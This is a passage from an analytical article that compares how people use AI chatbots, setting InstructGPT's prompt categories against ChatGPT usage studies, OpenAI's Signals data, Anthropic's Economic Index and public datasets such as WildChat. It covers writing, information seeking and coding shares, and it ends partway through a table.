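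The sampling method may be a better explanation for the difference. The paper took one message per conversation, while Signals appears to sample messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. If people who look something up tend to ask once and leave, the paper would show a higher share for Seeking Information than Signals, as it did in mid-2025. In July 2024, however, the paper's share was lower. Sampling can explain both results only if information-seeking conversations went from longer than average to shorter than average within a year. That may have happened if people started to use ChatGPT as a search engine, but OpenAI hasn't published the conversation lengths needed to check.

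The samples also differ in which users they include. Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, whereas the paper excluded only those with a declared age under 18. Accounts with no declared age are therefore in the paper's sample but not in Signals. They could explain the gap if their requests changed a lot over the year, or if there were many more of them by the end of it.

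OpenAI may also have run the same prompts on a newer model. The annotators' labels differed most from those of the paper's model in separating Seeking Information from Practical Guidance, so another model could easily shift several points from one category to the other. But the shift would probably be in the same direction in both years.

The two series are best kept separate until OpenAI explains the gap between them. Joining the paper's 24% for mid-2025 to Signals' 20.2% for September 2026 would make information seeking appear to have fallen, when its share within Signals rose from 18.3% to 20.2%.

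### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic analyses conversations with a tool called Clio, which can build categories from the conversations themselves, whereas OpenAI's classifier starts with a fixed list. Clio summarises each conversation under several headings, such as what the user asked for, and then groups conversations with similar summaries into clusters. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio to study 249,834 Claude.ai conversations under 17 headings, including how much was at stake and how polite the user was. Anthropic had first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total.

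Clusters can reveal uses that nobody thought to list in advance. They are less suited to measuring change, because new data can produce new clusters. For comparisons over time, the Economic Index relies heavily on O*NET. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how AI companies match conversations to O*NET. Anthropic arranged O*NET's tasks in a three-level hierarchy and has Claude place each conversation in it. These tasks are much more specific than the 332 activities that OpenAI uses. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) counts more than 3,000 different tasks in Claude.ai conversations from November 2025.

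O*NET lists things people do at work, so using it to classify other requests can be misleading. Requests for help with coursework fall under "Educational Instruction and Library", although most presumably come from students. A lonely person's request to talk doesn't fit any occupation well, except perhaps counselling.

The first Economic Index paper avoided part of this problem by including only conversations that might involve an occupational task, as Chatterji and colleagues note. That makes its shares larger than they would be in a sample of all conversations, which is one reason they are hard to compare with ChatGPT's. The paper's human checks were also small, covering 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random.

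Anthropic reports Claude.ai and API use separately. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude.ai data shows consumer use, and API data mostly business use. The API figures cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic. The June 2026 report combines chat with Cowork but treats Claude Code separately. The chat figures therefore no longer count a programmer who moves from the chat window to Claude Code, just as Signals no longer counts one who moves from ChatGPT to Codex.

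Before June 2026, each report used a sample from seven days. A one-week sample captures the rise in personal use of chat and Cowork from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, but it misses differences between weeks. For example, on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

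Inferring a trend from two of the older reports is therefore risky. People handed over a task with little further discussion in 27% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how quickly such use was growing. It suggests that new product features may have contributed to the November drop, but the choice of weeks could also explain part of the variation. Anthropic now samples some conversations every day, which should make later comparisons more reliable.

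The June report also introduced labels for what Claude produces. A classifier picks the main output of each conversation from more than 30 types, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. It identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. These labels are closer to InstructGPT's use-case categories than O*NET is, because they describe the form of the result without tying it to a job. A separate label records whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. The June report appears to be the latest in the series, so the output labels can't show a trend yet.

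### Checks from outside the companies

The companies choose what data to publish, and nobody else can rerun the analysis on the same conversations. In Guo's article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, says of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Researchers have tried to get around this by asking users for their conversations directly.

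The largest study of conversations shared from ordinary ChatGPT accounts is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from the panel's 65,689 adults, or about one per person per week. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28, based on what the person had written.

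The panel's health results show that the wording of the question can matter as much as the sample. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. When a classifier checks every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the share is 22%. Emotional support accounts for a fifth of that, and excluding it would leave nearly 18%. Most of the difference must therefore come from conversations that Rutgers University had classified under another main subject. 49% of people in the panel had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject.

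Panel members chose to take part, and people who would hate a stranger to see their conversations are less likely to do so. The panel also covers only one country. It can't resolve the discrepancy between OpenAI's two sources, because it began after the paper's data ended and its categories are based on subject, with no equivalent of Seeking Information.

WildChat, the collection on which OpenAI tested its classifier, contains conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to a chatbot. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the first release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fewer than half are in English. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a later release of about 4.8 million conversations that runs to the end of July 2025.

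Anyone can read WildChat's messages and check the labels, unlike with the companies' data. Chatterji and colleagues published their model's labels for 100,000 of the messages. But WildChat's users are an unusual group. The chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, so its users were probably more technical than most people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that they also had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. And they got GPT-4 free while OpenAI was charging for it, which may have attracted people who wanted to generate a lot of text.

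*AI Fiction in the Wild* argues that there is reason to doubt the companies' disclosures, since recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic or pornographic content. OpenAI's omission could result from its categories rather than concealment. None of the 24 is for erotica, so a sexual story would be counted as fiction or role play. Studies of WildChat can miss such content too. The standard public version of the later release excludes conversations flagged as toxic, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded explicit conversations before sampling.

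LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, has a million conversations from 2023. They come from a website where visitors could try many chatbots for free and compare their answers. People often went there to test the models, so riddles and trick questions are probably more common than in everyday use. InstructGPT's data also came from people trying out a model.

Developers also train and test models on public logs, so biases in the logs can affect more than usage research. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, a benchmark of real-world tasks built from WildChat.

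Reuel also co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. It covers 52 models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so researchers can apply the same labels to all of them, which no company report does. But it is small by comparison. Guo reports that it contains 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users, slightly fewer people than the roughly 5,500 customers whose prompts went into InstructGPT's reward-model data.

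## Matching the categories: generation, brainstorming, questions and rewriting

InstructGPT's labels describe the form of a task, while OpenAI's labels for ChatGPT describe what the user wants and what the message is about. Comparing the two means deciding how a request labelled under one scheme would be labelled under the other, and some of those decisions could almost as easily have gone the other way.

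InstructGPT's customers asked for new text much more often than ChatGPT's users do, and they asked factual questions less often. Both differences are too large to be explained by mismatches between the two sets of categories alone. The other eight categories match too loosely to show whether their shares rose or fell.

### Output or answers

The simplest comparison uses OpenAI's three labels for intent. Chatterji and colleagues instructed their classifier to label a message as Doing if it asks for output created mainly by the model. Their examples include making an email more formal, drafting a report, writing code and extracting company names from a text. By that definition, five of InstructGPT's categories are Doing: generation, rewrite, summarization, classification and extract. They make up 61.8% of the prompts. Open and closed QA are Asking and make up 15.0%.

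Brainstorming, at 11.2%, could count as either Asking or Doing. Someone who wants ten science fiction books to read next is asking for advice, which OpenAI counts as Asking, but a list of ten product names is closer to finished output because the user will probably use one of them. The brainstorming examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mostly look like requests for advice, but the researchers invented them, so they are weak evidence about the real prompts. It's therefore safer to run the comparison with brainstorming in each category.

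| Group | InstructGPT, brainstorming as Doing | InstructGPT, brainstorming as Asking | ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | 73.0% | 61.8% | 40% |
| Asking | 15.0% | 26.2% | 49% |
| Chat and other (InstructGPT) or Expressing (ChatGPT) | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11% |

Either way, InstructGPT's prompts contain far more Doing and far less Asking.

The close agreement in the last row is a coincidence. Expressing means that the user wants neither information nor output, but InstructGPT's chat category contains scripted dialogues that can end with an ordinary question, such as the one to Marv about the first airplane flight. Some of InstructGPT's 11.9% therefore belongs in the Asking row.

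Even if every chat prompt and every "other" prompt were a question, and brainstorming also counted as Asking, the total would be 38.1%, below ChatGPT's 49%. Some classification prompts are arguably questions too, such as a request to rate someone's sarcasm from 1 to 10. Adding the whole classification category brings the total to 41.6%. To reach 49%, about one in six generation prompts would also have to be a question.

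OpenAI's classifier also chose Doing slightly too often, so the true gap is probably a little wider.

The gap also depends on the date. In July 2024, ChatGPT messages were evenly split between Asking and Doing, with just under 8% Expressing, so Doing made up about 46%. By late June 2025, Doing had fallen to 34.6% and Asking had reached 51.6%. Doing was 16 to 27 percentage points less common on ChatGPT than in InstructGPT's prompts in July 2024, and 27 to 38 points less common in late June 2025, depending on whether brainstorming counts as Doing.

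InstructGPT's customers were mostly developers trying out a commercial product, so ChatGPT's work-related messages may be a fairer comparison. About 56% of these were Doing and 35% were Asking. That is much closer to InstructGPT's mix, though the Doing share is still below the lower of InstructGPT's two figures.

### A match for each category

A more detailed comparison requires matching each of ChatGPT's 24 categories to one or more of InstructGPT's ten labels. For each category, the table below lists every InstructGPT label that could reasonably fit the definition or examples in OpenAI's instructions to its classifier.

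Most of the shares in the table come from Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025), which reproduces the breakdown from Chatterji and colleagues' study in whole percentages. Rediff describes them as shares of users, but the study counted messages. The table uses more exact figures where the study's text gives them.

| ChatGPT category | Share of messages | Possible InstructGPT labels |
|---|---|---|
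| Edit or critique provided text | 11% | Rewrite, summarization |
| Personal writing or communication | 8% | Generation |
| Translation | 5% | Rewrite, open QA |
| Argument or summary generation | 4% | Generation, summarization, open QA |
| Write fiction | 1% | Generation |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Open QA, brainstorming, generation |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | Open QA, closed QA, brainstorming |
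| Creative ideation | 4% | Brainstorming |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 6% | Open QA, brainstorming, generation |
| Mathematical calculation | 3% | Open QA |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | Closed QA, extract, classification, summarization, generation |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Generation, open QA, rewrite |
| Create an image | 4% | None |
| Analyze an image; generate or retrieve other media | 2% together | None for images; generation or open QA for other media |
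| Specific information | 18% | Open QA |
| Purchasable products | 2% | Open QA, brainstorming |
| Cooking and recipes | 1% | Open QA, generation |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2% | Chat, other |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Chat, open QA, brainstorming |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | Chat |
| Asking about the model; other; unclear | 5% together | Any |

Translation mostly matches rewriting, where Ouyang and colleagues put it, but one of OpenAI's translation examples, "How do you say Happy Birthday in Hindi?", is a question. Health advice has no single match because it can be an answer to a question, a list of tips or a full training plan. Tutoring matches brainstorming because Ouyang and colleagues gave that label to a question about key points for studying Ancient Greece.

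The table gives a range for each InstructGPT label. The lower bound adds up the ChatGPT categories that fit only that label, and the upper bound adds up every category that could fit it. For brainstorming, the lower bound is 4%, which is creative ideation alone. The upper bound is 38%, which also includes how-to advice, tutoring, health, products, relationships and the unclassified messages.

| InstructGPT label | Share of InstructGPT prompts | ChatGPT, lower bound | ChatGPT, upper bound |
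|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 9% | 40% |
| Open QA | 12.4% | 21% | 71% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 4% | 38% |
| Chat | 8.4% | 0% | 9% |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | 0% | 25% |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 0% | 20% |
| Classification | 3.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Other | 3.5% | 0% | 7% |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | 0% | 16% |
| Extract | 1.9% | 0% | 5% |

The ranges are wide and overlap because the same doubtful message counts towards several upper bounds. They cover only uncertainty about the matching, not mistakes by OpenAI's classifier. The rounded shares also add up to nearly 102%, so any bound could be off by a point or two.

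### Generation and open questions

Generation's share fell most clearly. It was 45.6% for InstructGPT, and its upper bound in the later data is 40%. That bound counts every message about fixing a car, losing weight or cooking salmon as a request for a piece of writing, which is clearly unrealistic. Adding every request for an image raises it to 44%, still below InstructGPT's share.

A more realistic estimate starts from the 40% of ChatGPT messages labelled Doing. Subtracting editing (about 11 points), translation (5) and images (4) leaves 20% of all messages for new text of every kind, including code, slides, lists of ideas and training plans. That share would be somewhat larger if the classifier labelled some editing and translation messages as Asking, as it may well have done with "How do you say Happy Birthday in Hindi?" So generation probably makes up 20% to 25% of ChatGPT messages, about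 half its share of InstructGPT's prompts.

Open questions, by contrast, make up a larger share of ChatGPT messages than of InstructGPT's prompts. ChatGPT's specific information and calculation categories fit almost only under open QA, and together they account for 21% of messages, compared with 12.4% of InstructGPT's prompts. To remove the difference, about 40% of those messages would have to be misclassified, with no open questions wrongly placed in other categories. The known errors go the other way, since OpenAI's classifier put fewer messages under Seeking Information than its annotators did.

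Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the same messages by O*NET work activity, and 19.3% came under "getting information". That share is close to the lower bound, but it is only modest support because annotators often disagreed about those activities.

The true figure is probably well above 21%, because most how-to and tutoring messages are questions too. OpenAI classifies "How do black holes work?" as tutoring, but InstructGPT's labelers would surely have called it open QA. Adding just the how-to and tutoring categories brings the total to about 40%.

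The label now covers somewhat different questions. InstructGPT could answer only from what it had learned in training, so there was little point in asking it about recent events. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI's examples of specific information include a question, in French, about which teams had reached that month's Champions League final.

### The categories that can't be settled

The apparent fall from 11.2% for brainstorming to 4% for creative ideation is probably an artefact of the labels. OpenAI's examples of creative ideation include themes for a photography project and names for a coffee shop, and none of the InstructGPT examples described so far clearly belongs with them. The request for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career could be personal reflection, the request for key points about Ancient Greece would be tutoring, and the request for science fiction books might be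 a product recommendation. If InstructGPT's real brainstorming prompts were like these, most of them would now fall under Practical Guidance and other topics.

ChatGPT's scheme has no category for classification, extraction or closed QA, which together made up 8% of InstructGPT's prompts. The nearest is data analysis, at 0.4%. By the scheme's definitions, a request to list every place name in an article should count as "other", but OpenAI's instructions also tell the classifier that "other" should be "pretty rare". A model following both may well put the request under editing, because the user supplied a text.

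Developers also tend to automate this sort of work, and neither dataset includes prompts from finished applications. A low share in both would therefore be weak evidence that language models rarely do these tasks.

Chat is the hardest label to match. InstructGPT's chat prompts were recognizable by their script format, but every ChatGPT message is part of a conversation, so format no longer separates chat from other categories. OpenAI's classifier instead labels the latest message by the request it contains. A scripted exchange about a cancelled subscription, which was labeled chat in 2021, might now be labeled how-to advice.

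Rewrite and summarization are easier to compare as a pair, because most of the confusion is between the two. OpenAI classifies "Please shorten this paragraph" as editing, while InstructGPT's labelers could have chosen either category. Together, the two make up 10.8% of InstructGPT's prompts. On ChatGPT, they make up at least 11%, from editing alone, and at most 30%. So people ask ChatGPT to change text they provide at least about as often as InstructGPT's customers did, and probably more often.

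### New text and changed text

The balance between writing new text and reworking existing text appears to have reversed. InstructGPT's customers sent 4.2 generation prompts for every rewrite or summarization prompt. The separate prompt counts give the same ratio. Continuation-style prompts belong with new text because customers used them to extend a text without changing the original.

Chatterji and colleagues report that about two thirds of Writing messages on ChatGPT ask for changes to text that the user has supplied. They reach that figure by adding the categories for editing, translation, and argument or summary generation.

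The third of these categories shouldn't count as changed text. OpenAI's instructions define it as creating arguments or summaries "on topics not provided in detail by the user", and one of the examples is a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which is new text. Counting the whole category that way lowers the share of changed text from two thirds to about 55%. But the classifier may not have followed the definition closely and may have included requests to summarize pasted articles, since the category has "summary" in its name. The true share is therefore probably between those two figures.

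The Writing category also leaves out many requests for new text. Chatterji and colleagues count a request for a printable recovery plan after a sports injury as Practical Guidance, slides for a tax law conference and a spreadsheet for mortgage payments as Multimedia, and a Python function as Technical Help. InstructGPT's labelers would probably have put all of these under generation. The rough estimate of 20% for new text from the Doing messages includes them.

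| | New text | Changed text | New text for each request to change text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 45.6% | 10.8% | 4.2 |
| ChatGPT, Writing only, as Chatterji and colleagues count it | 9% | 20% | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT, Writing only, with essays and summaries as new text | 13% | 16% | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT, all Doing messages except images, with essays and summaries as new text | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |

The last row, which includes plans, slides and code, is the fairest comparison with InstructGPT. By that count, new text went from about four times as common as changed text to only slightly more common, so "reversed" is too strong.

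Most of that shift comes from new text, whose share fell by more than half. The share of changed text rose from about 11% to 16%, or to 20% on the researchers' own count.

InstructGPT's filters may account for some of the difference, since the length limit mostly affected prompts with a pasted document. But even if the filters removed half of all rewrite and summarization prompts and no generation prompts, generation prompts would still have outnumbered the other two combined by 2.1 to 1 before filtering.

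Follow-up messages could matter more. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a cover letter may then ask it to shorten the letter, and then to make it less stiff. The classifier would probably label both follow-ups as editing. If every request for new text led to two such revisions, two thirds of the messages would be edits. Chatterji and colleagues don't report how many of the edits were changes to ChatGPT's own text.

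The Playground had no follow-ups of this kind. A customer who disliked the cover letter could paste it into a new prompt with instructions for changing it, which would count as a rewrite, or could adjust the original prompt and run it again. The second option is less work, but it produces a near-duplicate of a generation prompt, which OpenAI's filter might remove. The ratios therefore partly reflect two different ways of getting a satisfactory letter. They would be easier to interpret if OpenAI published the categories of first messages separately.

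### Writing, information and images since 2024

OpenAI's Signals data extends the comparison to September 2026, but only for the seven broad topics, so it can't update the table of 24 categories. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files in the latest release.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
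| Practical Guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Seeking Information | 16.7% | 20.2% | +3.5 |
| Technical Help | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| Self-Expression and Other/Unknown (by subtraction) | 7.6% | 16.9% | +9.3 |

Writing, the topic closest to what InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted, lost more of its share than any other topic. Two thirds of the fall had happened by June 2025, when its share was 25.7%, and the decline has been slower since.

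People sent more Writing messages even as Writing's share of all messages fell. Chatterji and colleagues found that the total number of messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, so the number of Writing messages must have more than tripled.

In August 2026, Seeking Information overtook Writing for the first time, by 20.7% to 20.6%, as Search Engine Journal reported. Writing was ahead again in September. With a sample of a million messages, the margin of error on a gap between two shares of that size is about 0.13 percentage points, so the August result could be chance. (The global figures are the most precise ones in the release. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* warns that series based on small parts of the sample, such as the topics within a single US state, vary more.)

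The rise in Seeking Information looks smaller when work and personal messages are separated. It made up between 10.7% and 12.1% of work-related messages in every month from July 2024 to July 2026, then rose to 15.2% by September. Over the whole period, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total. Those figures imply that Seeking Information already made up about 22% or 23% of personal messages in July 2024, and it made up about 23% in September 2026. The overall rise therefore came mostly from personal messages becoming a larger share of the total.

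In OpenAI's O*NET data for the United States, "getting information" fell from 11.6% of work messages in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026. The data covers one country and uses a different set of categories, so this fall doesn't contradict the rise in Seeking Information, but it is another reason to be cautious about that rise.

OpenAI partly explains why these figures differ from those of the 2025 study. Its *Download data and methodology*, in an edition covering data up to December 2025, confirms that Signals, unlike the study, samples messages directly, and says this results in "some variations in reported shares". It doesn't mention Seeking Information or explain why the gap in that category changed direction between 2024 and 2025.

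The choice of series makes little difference to the comparison with InstructGPT. In both, Writing falls and Seeking Information stays above InstructGPT's 12.4% for open QA throughout.

Multimedia has no equivalent in the InstructGPT data because the model could not read or produce images. Multimedia's share of ChatGPT use jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI added a new image generator in late March. Chatterji and colleagues found that the surge faded but the share stayed well above its earlier level.

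Because shares have to add up to 100%, growth in image requests lowers every other topic's share, even if people want just as much text as before. If we correct for this by leaving Multimedia out of the total, Writing falls from 34.8% to 23.5%, a drop of 11.3 points instead of 12.7, so images account for little of the decline. If anything, the correction is slightly too large, because Multimedia includes some slides and spreadsheets that InstructGPT's labelers could have treated as text.

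### What Claude produces

Anthropic's output labels from June 2026 allow a more direct comparison with InstructGPT's categories. In chat and Cowork, explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Grouped more broadly, conversational outputs such as explanations made up about a third, written deliverables such as documents and presentations another third, and code and technical work about a sixth.

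Written deliverables and code roughly correspond to generation, rewriting and the other InstructGPT categories in the Doing group. They make up about half of Claude conversations, compared with at least 61.8% of InstructGPT prompts and 40% of ChatGPT messages. Conversational outputs make up a third of Claude conversations, which also falls between the shares for InstructGPT, where questions are at most 26.2% of prompts, and ChatGPT, where Asking is 49% of messages.

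These comparisons are loose because Anthropic counts conversations while OpenAI counts messages, and the Claude figures are a year newer than the ChatGPT study. The Claude figures also exclude Claude Code, where explanations are less common. Including it would move Claude's mix closer to InstructGPT's, at least in the broad split between requests for output and requests for answers.

The purpose of a conversation makes a large difference to its output:

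| Output | Work | Coursework | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | 20% | 21% | 6% |
| Explanations | 9% | 20% | 25% |

Email drafts (7%) and analyses and summaries (6%) were also common at work. Recommendations were the second most common output in personal conversations, at 22%. Reports were more than three times as likely at work as in personal conversations, while explanations were nearly three times as likely in personal conversations. InstructGPT's prompts look more like work conversations than personal ones for both Claude and ChatGPT.

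Some kinds of writing in InstructGPT's generation category also divide sharply between work and personal use in Claude conversations. One of the InstructGPT researchers' examples is a Facebook advertisement, and 80% of the Claude conversations that produced marketing content were for work. Another is a short story about a bear at the beach, and more than 80% of the Claude conversations that produced creative writing were personal, mostly fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. InstructGPT's category doesn't separate work from personal use, and a developer testing a story app could have sent the same prompt as a parent who wanted a bedtime story.

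Claude's labels don't show how much of the text was new and how much was edited. Translations have their own type, but a report that Claude wrote from scratch and one that it corrected would presumably both be labeled as documents. Comparing Claude with InstructGPT therefore requires combining generation and rewriting, which together make up 52.2% of InstructGPT's prompts.

### Labelling the same messages twice

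Most of the uncertainty in these matches would disappear if somebody applied both sets of labels to the same messages. WildChat is an obvious place to do it, because a large set of its messages already has public labels from OpenAI's classifier. Annotators would need to add only InstructGPT's ten labels. They could then work out how often each ChatGPT category corresponds to each InstructGPT label, and apply those proportions to ChatGPT's real mix:

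share of label L = Σ P(L | c) × share of c

The sum runs over the 24 ChatGPT categories, and P(L | c) is the proportion of messages in category c that annotators give label L. For example, if 30% of health messages on WildChat were requests for a plan or other writing, health would add 1.8 percentage points to generation's share on ChatGPT, because health makes up 6% of messages there.

The annotators could spend more of their effort on how-to advice and health, which account for nearly half of the gap between the lower and upper bounds for generation. Labeling a few hundred messages from each category would narrow that gap considerably.

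This method takes only the proportions within each category from WildChat, because its overall mix would be misleading. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, describes an analysis in which Jeremy B. Merrill and Rachel Lerman of the Washington Post sorted 458 WildChat queries by hand and classed 21% as creative writing and role play. On ChatGPT, fiction and role play together make up between 1% and 2% of messages. The two groups of users look very different, even with a generous allowance for different definitions.

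The Post's categories don't correspond directly to InstructGPT's either. Homework help made up 18%, search and other inquiries 17%, and work or business 15%. A homework query could be a request for an essay, a question about photosynthesis or a paragraph to correct. InstructGPT's labelers would have put these in three different categories.

Annotators would also have to infer what the InstructGPT labels mean from examples, since Ouyang and colleagues published no definitions. The proportions in WildChat might not hold for ChatGPT, because WildChat's users may ask for more finished plans and fewer quick tips than ChatGPT's users do, even within the same category.

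OpenAI could avoid both problems by running its current classifier on the original InstructGPT prompts, if it still has them. The classifier is automatic, so nobody would need to read the prompts again. The two sets of requests would then have the same labels, though they would still differ in how OpenAI collected and filtered them.

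## Coding

None of InstructGPT's ten use-case categories is for code, so the category counts don't show how many of its prompts concerned programming. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes code and non-English text as "a tiny minority of our fine-tuning data" but gives no figure for code. Programming makes up about 4% of the messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, while computing work made up more than a third of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's early counts. Coding was therefore very probably underrepresented in InstructGPT's training prompts, and the gap is much larger in comparison with Claude than with ChatGPT.

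### What "a tiny minority" could mean

The ten categories describe the form of a task, so requests about code could fall under most of them. Writing a script would be generation, and converting it to another language would be rewriting. A question about a pasted function would probably be closed QA. The researchers' example, which asks what language some Java code is in, is classification. Generation alone accounts for 45.6% of prompts, so the published table could include many coding requests without identifying them.

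The example prompts suggest that customers' prompts rarely contained code. The researchers invented 36 prompts to resemble those customers sent to InstructGPT and 26 to resemble those sent to GPT-3, and only one of the 62, a question about Java, contains code. This is weak evidence, because they chose the examples to illustrate the categories, not to reproduce their proportions.

The comparison with other languages is a little more informative. Ouyang and colleagues measured non-English prompts at 4% of the total but suspected the true share was at most about 1%. If they called that share a "tiny minority", code was presumably about as rare. They also call both non-English and coding instructions "very rare", which would be an odd description of 4% of prompts. For code, 2% is probably a high estimate, and the share could easily have been below 1%.

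OpenAI's filters may have removed some of the code that customers sent. People debugging a program tend to submit the same code repeatedly with a different question at the end, and deduplication was best at catching this pattern. The limit on prompt length would have excluded long source files.

The labelers were another filter, since those who couldn't read Python were supposed to skip comparisons between Python functions. Code prompts were therefore less likely than others to get ranked answers, but they could still appear in the third training step, which used no labelers.

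### The separate models for code

From August 2021, OpenAI offered developers Codex, a separate set of programming models derived from GPT-3 and trained further on source code. A customer who wanted a working function had an obvious reason to try Codex before InstructGPT. The InstructGPT researchers collected only prompts that customers sent to InstructGPT models, so their dataset excluded requests to Codex.

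This probably explains much of the lack of code, but it can't explain all of it. Customers had been sending prompts to the first InstructGPT model since January 2021, about seven months before Codex became available. Ouyang and colleagues don't offer Codex as an explanation, and they don't break the prompts down by date, so we can't check whether code became rarer after August.

For the earlier months, the most likely reason is that OpenAI marketed GPT-3 mainly as a tool for working with text and admitted developers whose applications described such uses. The researchers call the prompts "our customers' natural language task distribution". Customers may also have asked for code, found the results poor and stopped asking.

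OpenAI has reused the name Codex, which it gave to its 2021 models, for a different product. The newer Codex, which OpenAI excludes from its current usage figures, is a coding agent, a system that can carry out a programming task in many steps after a single instruction.

### ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages between May 2024 and June 2025 concerned computer programming. Mathematical calculation made up another 3% and data analysis 0.4%. These three categories form the Technical Help topic, so programming accounted for about 55% of it. The true shares may be slightly higher, since the classifier assigned fewer messages to Technical Help than human annotators did.

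Technical Help fell steeply over the period the average covers, from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. If programming stayed at 55% of the topic throughout, it fell from about 6.6% of messages to 2.8%.

In OpenAI's Signals data, the decline continues to September 2026, when the figure was 4.6%. According to Rijo's article and OpenAI's documentation for the first version of Signals, this topic includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming. The summary at the top of the article calls it only "coding help". Programming alone must therefore have been below 4.6%, but the topic files contain only the combined figure. If programming made up 55% of the topic, it would have been about 2.5% of messages. If mathematics had stayed at 3% of all messages, programming and data analysis together would have been 1.6%.

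Technical Help messages fell as a share of ChatGPT's traffic, but their number roughly doubled between July 2024 and July 2025 because total traffic grew so quickly.

Part of the fall in share comes from the growth of personal use, where technical questions are less common. But Technical Help also fell within work messages, from 18% to just over 10%. In June 2024, about 47% of messages were for work, which implies that Technical Help made up about 7% of personal messages. Had both rates stayed the same while work fell to 27% of messages, as it did by June 2025, the overall share would have dropped from 12% to about

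0.27 × 18% + 0.73 × 7% ≈ 10%

The growth of personal use therefore explains about two of the seven points. The rest comes from technical requests growing more slowly than other requests, both at work and outside it.

Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to code editors that reach a model through the API and to agents such as Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) likewise says that Codex is "likely shifting technical work toward coding agents". This is plausible, but the published data can't confirm it because it doesn't follow the same users from ChatGPT to Codex. Technical messages at work also nearly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so any such move in that first year could only have slowed the growth of ChatGPT's coding use.

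These figures also leave out ChatGPT's company accounts, which probably contain more code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work*, programming, writing, research and analysis together make up most messages in an organization's first three months of use. Engineering, analytics and IT staff account for a large part of this early use. But programming's share can't be worked out from the combined figure, and the mix could change once other departments start using ChatGPT regularly.

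### Claude

Anthropic's first Economic Index paper, from early 2025, matched 37% of the Claude conversations in its sample to computer and mathematical occupations. This O*NET group is broader than programming because it includes computer support staff. A question about a printer that won't connect could count, whereas OpenAI's classifier would probably label it how-to advice. Chatterji and colleagues give 33% as the closest figure for programming among work-related Claude conversations.

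In September 2025, Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of Claude.ai use and a higher share of API traffic. This is unsurprising, since companies that sell coding tools often use Claude through the API. InstructGPT's dataset excluded finished applications, so it would not have included that kind of use.

By June 2026, the most prominent coding figure was much lower. Anthropic reported that code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, was the main output of about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. The earlier 36% describes the subject of a conversation, while this figure describes what Claude produced. A programmer who asks why a function returns the wrong value may get an explanation, and that conversation would count towards the earlier figure but not the later one. Some programmers surely did move to Claude Code, but the two figures don't show that coding's share of Claude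 conversations halved in less than a year.

ChatGPT usage data give a rough idea of how much this matters. Among work messages, requests for technical help split equally between Asking and Doing. If Claude's coding conversations split the same way, and only the Doing half ended in code, then an output share of one sixth would imply that about a third of conversations concerned code, which would leave hardly any decline. The calculation uses a proportion from another chatbot and from a topic that includes mathematics, so it can't rule out a real fall.

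In its June report, Anthropic says that roughly 30% of the 9,700 or so Claude users it surveyed worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which it describes as "comparable to their share of Claude usage". Anthropic doesn't specify which products this usage covers. If it includes Claude Code, the share for chat alone could be lower.

Some Claude Code sessions produce articles rather than code. At weekends, requests about backend architecture, API debugging and data storage drop most in Claude Code, while those about AI agent design, quantitative trading and games gain most. This suggests that people use Claude Code mainly to build software, but the report's main text gives no overall coding share for it.

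The main figures measure different things:

| Period | Product | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to June 2025 | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| July 2024 | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Technical Help messages, in the 2025 study | 12% |
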